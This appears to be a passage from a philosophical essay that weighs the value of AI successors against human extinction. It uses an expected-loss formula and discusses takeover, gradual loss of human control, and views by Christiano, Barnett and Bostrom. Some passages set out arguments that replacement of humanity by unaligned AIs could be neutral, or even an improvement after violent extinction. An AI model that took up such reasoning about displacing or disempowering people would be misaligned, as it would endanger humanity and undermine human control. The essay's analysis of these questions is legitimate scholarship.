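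Critics such as Torres and the physicist Max Tegmark compare this kind of selection to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Shiller is open to the comparison because he extends Savulescu's argument for choosing the best child to choosing the best kind of being. Defenders can answer that the worst crimes of eugenics were forced sterilisation and murder, which Shiller rules out. They can add that parents can leave a child's temperament to chance, but people who design a mind cannot avoid choosing its traits, because leaving a trait to chance is itself a design choice.

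These answers are adequate for creating new minds but not for replacing humanity. Eugenicists not only hoped for healthy babies but also ranked existing people and concluded that the world would be better if those they ranked low had no descendants. Shiller draws the same conclusion about all of humanity. He treats everyone alike, so his proposal lacks the bigotry of historical eugenics, and he would not coerce anyone. But these differences might not reassure a family that an influential movement was pressuring to have an artificial child.

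### Human dignity

Pope Leo XIV opposes the idea of replacement in *Magnifica humanitas*, his 2026 encyclical on Catholic teaching about AI. The bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick explains in The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?* that the Pope thinks AI is not human and can't replace what is valuable about humans, and that treating it as a god is idolatry. The Pope does not consider AI inherently evil. In a passage that Vox quotes, he says that when new forms of dehumanisation threaten human dignity, "ours is the pressing duty to remain profoundly human".

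Samuel finds this insufficient because humanity has always changed. Farming changed our jaws, and algorithms are changing our attention. She wants a humanism that lets us judge which changes to accept. The change in our jaws does not refute the Pope, however, since his view of dignity need not depend on any particular anatomy. A person keeps her dignity whether she changes or refuses to.

If every person has dignity, nobody may kill people or treat them as obsolete equipment because something better is available. Dignity is therefore a strong objection to violent replacement, and to the biologist's idea that only a select group will survive. It is a weaker objection to a gentle decline that everyone has chosen, because possible people who are never born have no dignity to violate. Someone who isn't religious may also wonder why a conscious AI that could love and reason would not have dignity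 too.

Kaebnick uses the encyclical to make a different point, which doesn't depend on faith. A founder of AGI House, a shared home for software developers, reportedly said that AI "displaces God". Plato asked whether things are good because the gods choose them, or whether the gods choose them because they are good. The question is easy to answer for AI, because nothing becomes good just because an AI chooses it, and an AI might choose to enslave or destroy us. The same problem affects Faggella's hope that a successor will find forms of value beyond our imagination, since if we can't recognise that value, we can only rely on the successor's judgment that it exists.

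### Replacement with and without killing

Artificial successors might replace humanity without anyone killing people or agreeing to the replacement. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. People can lose this ability even if no AI seizes it. The paper cites work by Jan Kulveit and others on how economies, cultures and states could gradually stop serving human preferences as they come to depend less on people. Couples might then have few children because they could not afford homes, while companies and governments spent their money on machines.

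The table compares three routes to the same population of happy AIs.

| | Everyone freely chooses artificial successors | People gradually lose control | AIs kill everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early deaths | None | Possibly many, if people can no longer get what they need | 8.2 billion |
| Consent | Yes, renewed by each generation | No, although people may agree to many of the steps | No |
| Time to change course | Decades or centuries | Some, but people have less and less power to use it | None |
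| Equivalence view | Not bad | Bad to the extent that people suffer, die early or can't live as they want | As bad as any other killing of everyone |
| Total view | An improvement if the AIs' lives are better than the human lives they replace | An improvement if the gain exceeds the harm on the way | Possibly still an improvement |

The last entry is the most troubling because, if the AIs' lives were good enough, the violent route would be better than human survival on the total view. Traditional utilitarianism similarly implies that it would be right to kill the inhabitants of Knutsson's paradise and replace them with slightly happier ones. Supporters of the total view can appeal to a separate rule against killing, but they can't say that the outcome would be worse. Contractualists avoid this problem because the AIs' future happiness gives no existing person a reason strong enough to outweigh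 a victim's objection to being killed.

People lose what Frick and Scheffler value in humanity itself whichever route they take, unless the AIs resemble us closely and carry on our history. That loss is easier to accept if people have chosen it. A family may be sad to sell the farm their great-grandparents built, but they have a very different complaint if someone forces them off it.

### What a defender would have to show

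Someone who wants to defend the successor case as an acceptable future would have to show at least the following:

1. The AIs have experiences, and the evidence for this goes beyond their ability to talk as people do.
2. Their lives would be good and would stay good after their makers were gone, including when resources ran short.
3. They would carry on enough of what people have reason to value besides well-being, or else their happiness would justify the loss.
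4. Humanity's disappearance would achieve something important that living alongside the AIs would not.
5. Nobody would die early, and nobody would face force or serious pressure to remain childless.
6. Everyone would have agreed without manipulation, and later generations could change their minds.
7. No company, government or movement would decide alone what the successors were like.

The fourth condition is easy to forget because people often compare a world of happy AIs with a world that has none. It doesn't apply to those who only want to create conscious AIs that live alongside people. They must still meet the first, second and seventh conditions and make sure the AIs are safe, but they don't need to persuade 8.2 billion people to be the last humans.

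## Estimating how much is at stake in AI risk

An AI that killed everyone would plainly fail the conditions for an acceptable successor, but what it did afterwards could still matter a great deal. It might create trillions of happy minds, or experience nothing, or depend on the labour of beings that suffer. A simple formula shows how much this changes the expected loss:

expected loss = p × (D + (1 − v) × F)

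Here p is the probability that AI causes human extinction. As before, D is the loss to people alive when extinction happens, and F is the value of the human future forgone. The share of F that the AIs would realise in our place is v. It is 0 if they produce nothing of value, 1 if they do as well as humans would have done, and above 1 if they do better. It is negative if they make the world worse than an empty one.

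### Working the formula

The table uses a 10 per cent risk, 8.2 billion people and Sagan's 500 trillion future lives. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Value is measured in good lives, so an F of −500 trillion means a future as bad as Sagan's would be good.

| View | F | v | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence view | Left out | Irrelevant | 820 million |
| Total view, worthless successors | 500 trillion | 0 | 50 trillion |
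| Total view, successors half as good | 500 trillion | 0.5 | 25 trillion |
| Total view, successors nearly as good | 500 trillion | 0.9 | 5 trillion |
| Total view, successors who mostly suffer | 500 trillion | −0.5 | 75 trillion |
| Pro-extinctionist view, worthless successors | −500 trillion | 0 | −50 trillion (a gain) |

If we ignore D, which is tiny beside F on the total view, a 10 per cent risk of replacement by AIs with a v of 0.9 is exactly as bad as a 1 per cent risk of extinction that leaves no successor:

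0.10 × (1 − 0.9) × F = 0.01 × F

But the first risk means 820 million expected deaths and the second 82 million, so an equivalence theorist would consider the first ten times as bad. On the total view, extinction becomes a gain once v exceeds about 1.00002.

Pro-extinctionists have less reason to welcome an AI takeover than the last row implies. When F is negative, v measures how much of the bad future the AIs would carry on. If they created twice as much misery as humans would have, v would be 2 and the expected gain of 50 trillion would become an expected loss of 50 trillion. Anyone who wants suffering to end should therefore consider what would replace humanity before hoping for a takeover.

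### What Christiano thinks AIs might be worth

Nobody knows v, so we have to average over its possible values. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the AIs experience nothing and v is 0, a 45 per cent chance that they have good lives and v is 0.8, and a 5 per cent chance that they suffer terribly and v is −2. The average is 0.36 − 0.10, or 0.26, so the small chance of terrible suffering lowers it by more than a quarter.

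Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (how to build AIs that try to do what people want), arrived at a similar figure in 2018 without any such calculation. He asked which unaligned AIs we could be content to leave in charge of the universe. He guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover about 25 per cent of the expected value we lose by building them, but said that more thought could move his guess down to zero or above 90 per cent.

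Christiano calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If extinction would leave nothing of value, a good successor must have a v above 0.9. This definition leaves out D, because he is mainly concerned with what AIs would do with other stars and galaxies, not with what would happen to people on Earth.

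Christiano thinks people confuse two reasons for caring about an AI. An AI that can suffer has a claim to decent treatment, but that doesn't mean we should be happy with whatever it wants to do with the universe. In the long run, its aims will matter much more than its own experiences. People who trust AIs to have worthwhile aims often think of them as our children. Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes Christiano's reply that it is just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and doing its own strange version of maximising profit. He also worries that companies will make AIs that are very good at attracting sympathy, so that anyone who doubts their value will look like a monster.

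Even so, Christiano thinks some unaligned AIs could be good successors. He imagines a simulation in which evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. We could test whether its members were kind to strangers and, if they were, give them control of the real world. They would not be trying to do what we want, but it is hard to see why their future should be worth much less than ours. He admits that nobody could build an AI this way in practice. The example shows that v could be high for some unaligned AIs, but not that it would be high for the ones companies train.

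He concludes that we should still try to build aligned AI, because it would give us time to think before making a decision we can't reverse. A good successor is his backup plan in case alignment proves too difficult.

### Whether human control would do better

Barnett is more favourable to unaligned AIs. He argues that on the total view, work on alignment may be roughly neutral, because it makes no difference whose preferences AIs satisfy as long as those who hold them matter morally. Alignment would help if it made conscious life more likely or more abundant, but he finds only weak reasons to think it would.

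One of Barnett's arguments is that consciousness may arise easily. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. A conscious paperclip maker might enjoy making paperclips, just as a person might enjoy owning an expensive watch. He also doubts that AIs trained largely on human writing would have goals as alien as making paperclips.

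The octopus is only modest evidence about AIs. It evolved a nervous system to keep a vulnerable body alive, as our ancestors did, whereas a program that predicts text has no such history. Barnett expects future AIs to face similar pressures if engineers train them to act in complex physical environments. That could happen, but it is a prediction about how engineers will build AIs.

His argument about humans is stronger. Few people are total utilitarians. Most of the conscious beings that people deliberately create are animals raised for food, and people with great wealth would probably spend most of it on themselves and their families. Whether their AI workers were conscious would depend mainly on whether conscious workers were cheaper, and the same would be true of AIs working for other AIs.

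This matters because v is a ratio. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 units, humans would achieve 20 and unaligned AIs would achieve 15. Then v is 0.75 and replacing us loses 5 units, even though the AIs achieve only 15% of what was possible. If humans would achieve 80, the same AIs have a v of about 0.19 and the loss is 65 units. A low opinion of humanity's future therefore makes extinction caused by AI seem less bad, because it lowers the estimate of F and raises the estimate of v.

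There are other reasons for a low opinion of a future under human control. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if we create AIs that matter morally, it will be extremely difficult both to avoid unaligned AIs and to avoid mistreating the AIs we make. A future under human control could therefore contain vast numbers of mistreated minds. Dale and Saad point out in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that some people are sociopaths and sadists, so it is far from obvious that AIs should share human preferences.

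One answer is that people's preferences might improve. In the discussion of *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, a contributor suggests judging the future by "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The contributor predicts that this process would reach the same conclusions whether it started from one particular person's mind or from everyone's. This is a bold prediction, because people have disagreed for centuries, but F could be large even if only some of them became wiser.

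A commenter on Barnett's post replies that if people keep control and later discover that AIs would have wonderful lives, they can still create them. This argument does not require confidence in humanity. Barnett answers that it arbitrarily privileges human values, since the people now alive will be replaced anyway, either by AIs or by the next generation. Another commenter adds that keeping the option open is valuable only if the people in control would use it well.

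Some arithmetic supports the first commenter. If v is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, it averages 1, so replacement looks neutral. But people who found out which it was could refuse the bad successors and make room for the good ones without killing anyone. That would be worth 0.25F more than deciding without knowing v, or 125 trillion lives on Sagan's figures. With only a one in ten chance that they would act on what they learned, the expected gain would still be 12.5 trillion lives. Barnett's uncertainty about v is therefore a poor reason to be indifferent to whether we keep control.

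A third commenter thinks Barnett pays too much attention to what AIs would consume. AIs might spend far more of their time working, and fear and stress could be useful to a clever worker. If so, a prosperous AI civilisation might still have a negative v.

### After an asteroid and after an AI

An asteroid might not leave v at zero either. Some small animals would probably survive it, and the other apes would survive a pathogen that infected only humans. Intelligence might then have time to evolve again before the Earth became uninhabitable. Suppose there is a one in five chance of this, and the new species would achieve half as much as humans would have. Then v would be 0.1 in the asteroid case, and the loss would be about 450 trillion lives instead of 500 trillion.

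AIs that survived us could prevent this by covering the land with machines or by stopping any new intelligent species from becoming a rival. Unlike a dead planet, they could also spread through space and take over places where other civilisations exist or would have arisen. If the AIs in the empty-machine case displaced civilisations worth 40 per cent as much as F, their v would be −0.4 and the loss would be 700 trillion.

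Barnett argues that extinction by AI may be less bad than people suppose because, unlike after an asteroid strike, an AI civilisation would take our place. He is right if the AIs are worth something. If v is 0.9, for example, the loss is about 50 trillion, a ninth of the loss from the asteroid. But if the AIs are worth nothing and spread widely, extinction by AI is worse than extinction by asteroid, because the AIs might displace other civilisations. Nobody knows whether such civilisations exist, or whether they would be any better than the AIs.

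On the equivalence view, none of this affects how bad human extinction is.

### Losing control without dying out

AI could also end humanity's control of its future without causing extinction. Chin and colleagues emphasise that control comes in degrees, so people may lose it over some matters and keep it over others. They also describe work by Bales on three ways AIs could disempower people: they might dominate us, make us unable to get what we want, or simply become the ones who determine humanity's future. In the last case, people might remain comfortable for a very long time.

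If they did, D would be small. How much of F we would lose depends on what F includes. Sagan's 500 trillion people all live on Earth. If AIs left the planet to us and we thrived there for 10 million years, we would lose almost none of that future, whoever controlled the rest of the galaxy. But if F includes the 10^17 digital lives considered earlier, Sagan's people are 0.5 per cent of it. Losing control would then be nearly as bad as extinction, unless the AIs did something valuable with the rest.

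People's comfort could also be temporary, since without power they would depend on the AIs' continued goodwill. An equivalence theorist has good reason to worry about that, because a peaceful loss of control could lead to a violent extinction later.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for deliberately letting AIs make most high-stakes decisions, but only once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. This might achieve more of F than people could by themselves. However, Chin and colleagues count the ability to change one's goals as part of control, so if people could never reverse the handover, they would have given up control permanently, even if the AIs governed well.

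### How likely people think extinction is

In 2020 Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next hundred years at one in ten. This estimate, now mainly of historical interest, was one philosopher's judgment, made before the current generation of AI systems existed, and it included catastrophes that some people would survive.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, counting a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction. The median estimate was 3 per cent among experts on AI risk and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human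 extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5 per cent.

When the second survey's question was reworded to cover only cases where the same outcomes resulted from people's inability to control AI, the median rose to 10 per cent, even though this is only one way those outcomes could happen. Answers that depend so much on wording are a rough guide at best, and both surveys are too old to reflect recent progress.

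In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) writes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, regard disaster as almost certain. But even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent amounts to about 31 million expected deaths. People whose estimates of p differ by a factor of ten or more can therefore agree that the risk is serious.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic, and traced the disagreement mostly to forecasts and to beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could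 recover from its failures.

This suggests that new evidence could narrow the disagreement about p, but it is less informative about v, which depends partly on values. Podcast guests are also an unusual group, and the language models had to infer the 42.5 per cent of value judgments that speakers left unstated. Surveys that ask only about extinction also leave out v. If two respondents both answer 5 per cent, but one imagines an empty-machine case and the other a civilisation of happy AIs, the expected loss on the total view is very different.

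### Whether delay would cost lives

AI might also save lives. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom thinks superintelligent AI could cure disease and reverse ageing. If it could, each year of delay would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Someone who cares only about existing people would have to weigh those deaths against the ones AI might cause.

Bostrom does this in his paper, leaving future generations aside. He first compares never building superintelligence with building it at once. Without it, he assumes people have an average of 40 years left. With it, the survivors would permanently have the low death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which implies about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that everyone dies at the start, building it increases life expectancy when:

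(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. Bostrom therefore compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette.

The 97 per cent limit depends heavily on the assumptions. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. If we kept the 1,400 years but discounted later years at 3 per cent a year, it would be about 44 per cent. Life expectancy is also an average, so it can make a terrible gamble look attractive. It would rise from 40 years to 140 even with a 90 per cent chance that everybody would die immediately. Bostrom recognises that few people would accept even a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, and he makes some allowance for this in his later models.

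Those models also include the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. If the risk is low, it is usually best not to wait. If it is higher, the best delay is typically a few years, though it can be much longer when the risk is very high and safety research is slow. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study the actual system. In many of his scenarios, it is therefore best to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before fully deploying it.

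One of Bostrom's simplifications exaggerates the harm of a short delay. He gives everyone a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, so that people have an average of 40 years left. That would mean 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. If the risk from AI is now 20 per cent, then at his death rate, waiting a year improves people's chances of surviving to benefit from AI only if the risk falls below about 18 per cent. At the real death rate, a fall to just under 19.4 per cent is enough.

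Barnett is more opposed to delay. He cites the economist Chad Jones, whose models show that on one common assumption about how people value wealth, a one-in-three chance of extinction could be worth taking for the benefits of AI. On another common assumption, under which extra wealth soon loses most of its value, people should accept much less risk unless AI also extends their lives. Barnett thinks delay probably harms existing people if the risk is below one in three, which is a limit on the risk worth taking rather than an estimate of the actual risk.

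Even if a risk is worth taking, it may be better to wait before taking it. A patient might reasonably accept an operation with a 20 per cent chance of death, but if waiting a month would reduce the chance to 5 per cent, she should probably wait. Barnett accepts that a brief pause could help existing people if it made AI much safer, but he doubts that it would.

Counting future people greatly changes the comparison. The next table shows how much a one-year delay would have to reduce p to be worthwhile. It counts every life equally and assumes that AI would otherwise have prevented all 62 million deaths that year, which is the assumption least favorable to delay.

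| Who counts | v | Reduction in p needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | Irrelevant | About 1 in 130 |
| Sagan's future people as well | 0.9 | About 1 in 800,000 |
| Sagan's future people as well | 0 | About 1 in 8 million |

Barnett says that people who value the human species for its own sake would delay a cure for ageing by 100 years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On Sagan's figures, a supporter of the total view would do the same unless v was above about 0.999. Barnett's case against long delays therefore holds only if future people count for little, or if AIs would do better than humans or almost exactly as well.

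Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds Bostrom's support for moving fast "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. A critic on the forum LessWrong complains that Bostrom's calculation in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems, but that people will still quote it in favour of acceleration. The reply there is that concern for existing people may be one part of a more plausible view, and so is worth examining by itself. According to the forum version of the paper, Bostrom had also planned to examine the best timing for reducing existential risk, but left it for later work that might never be done.

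That defence is reasonable, but a calculation of average life expectancy leaves out some interests of even existing people. Bostrom notes that old and sick people gain most from an early launch, while healthy young people have more time to wait. The young could object to being put at risk without their consent, just as the healthy woman could object to being put at risk so that researchers could develop new medicines for a dying man.

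Delay could also go badly. Bostrom warns that a pause might come too early and discredit later ones, move AI work to the military or to less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. But leaving the timing to developers is also dangerous. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. If a developer would refuse to launch at a 30 per cent risk but go ahead at 15 per cent, a discovery that halved the risk could increase the danger to everyone else by prompting a launch.

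### What nearly every view supports

Cutting p by one percentage point would save an average of 82 million people alive today, not counting future lives. That is enough to justify a great deal of work on AI safety, even for someone who thinks F is zero. Someone could deny that cutting p improves the expected outcome only if they thought the future would be bad enough to outweigh the deaths, or that the AIs would do better than humans. Most people who hold either view would still oppose killing anyone.

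| Aim | Does it depend on F? | Does it depend on v? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping AI from killing everyone | Only if F is negative | Only if v is above 1 |
| Not creating AIs that suffer terribly | No | No |
| Delaying AI for decades to reduce p slightly | Yes | Yes |
| Treating a comfortable loss of control as nearly as bad as extinction | Yes | Yes |
| Making unaligned AIs better successors | Yes | Yes, since the aim is to raise v |

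The second aim has unusually broad support. Suffering AIs reduce the value of the future on the total view, and many pro-extinctionists oppose all suffering. Narveson's argument against creating miserable children would also apply to suffering AIs.

People disagree most about the last aim. If p is 10 per cent and v is 0, then on the total view, raising v to 0.1 has almost exactly the same value as reducing p to 9 per cent, since each prevents an expected loss of about 5 trillion lives. A supporter of the total view with money for only one project should choose whichever is easier. An equivalence theorist should always choose to reduce p, because raising v would not save any of the people AI might kill.
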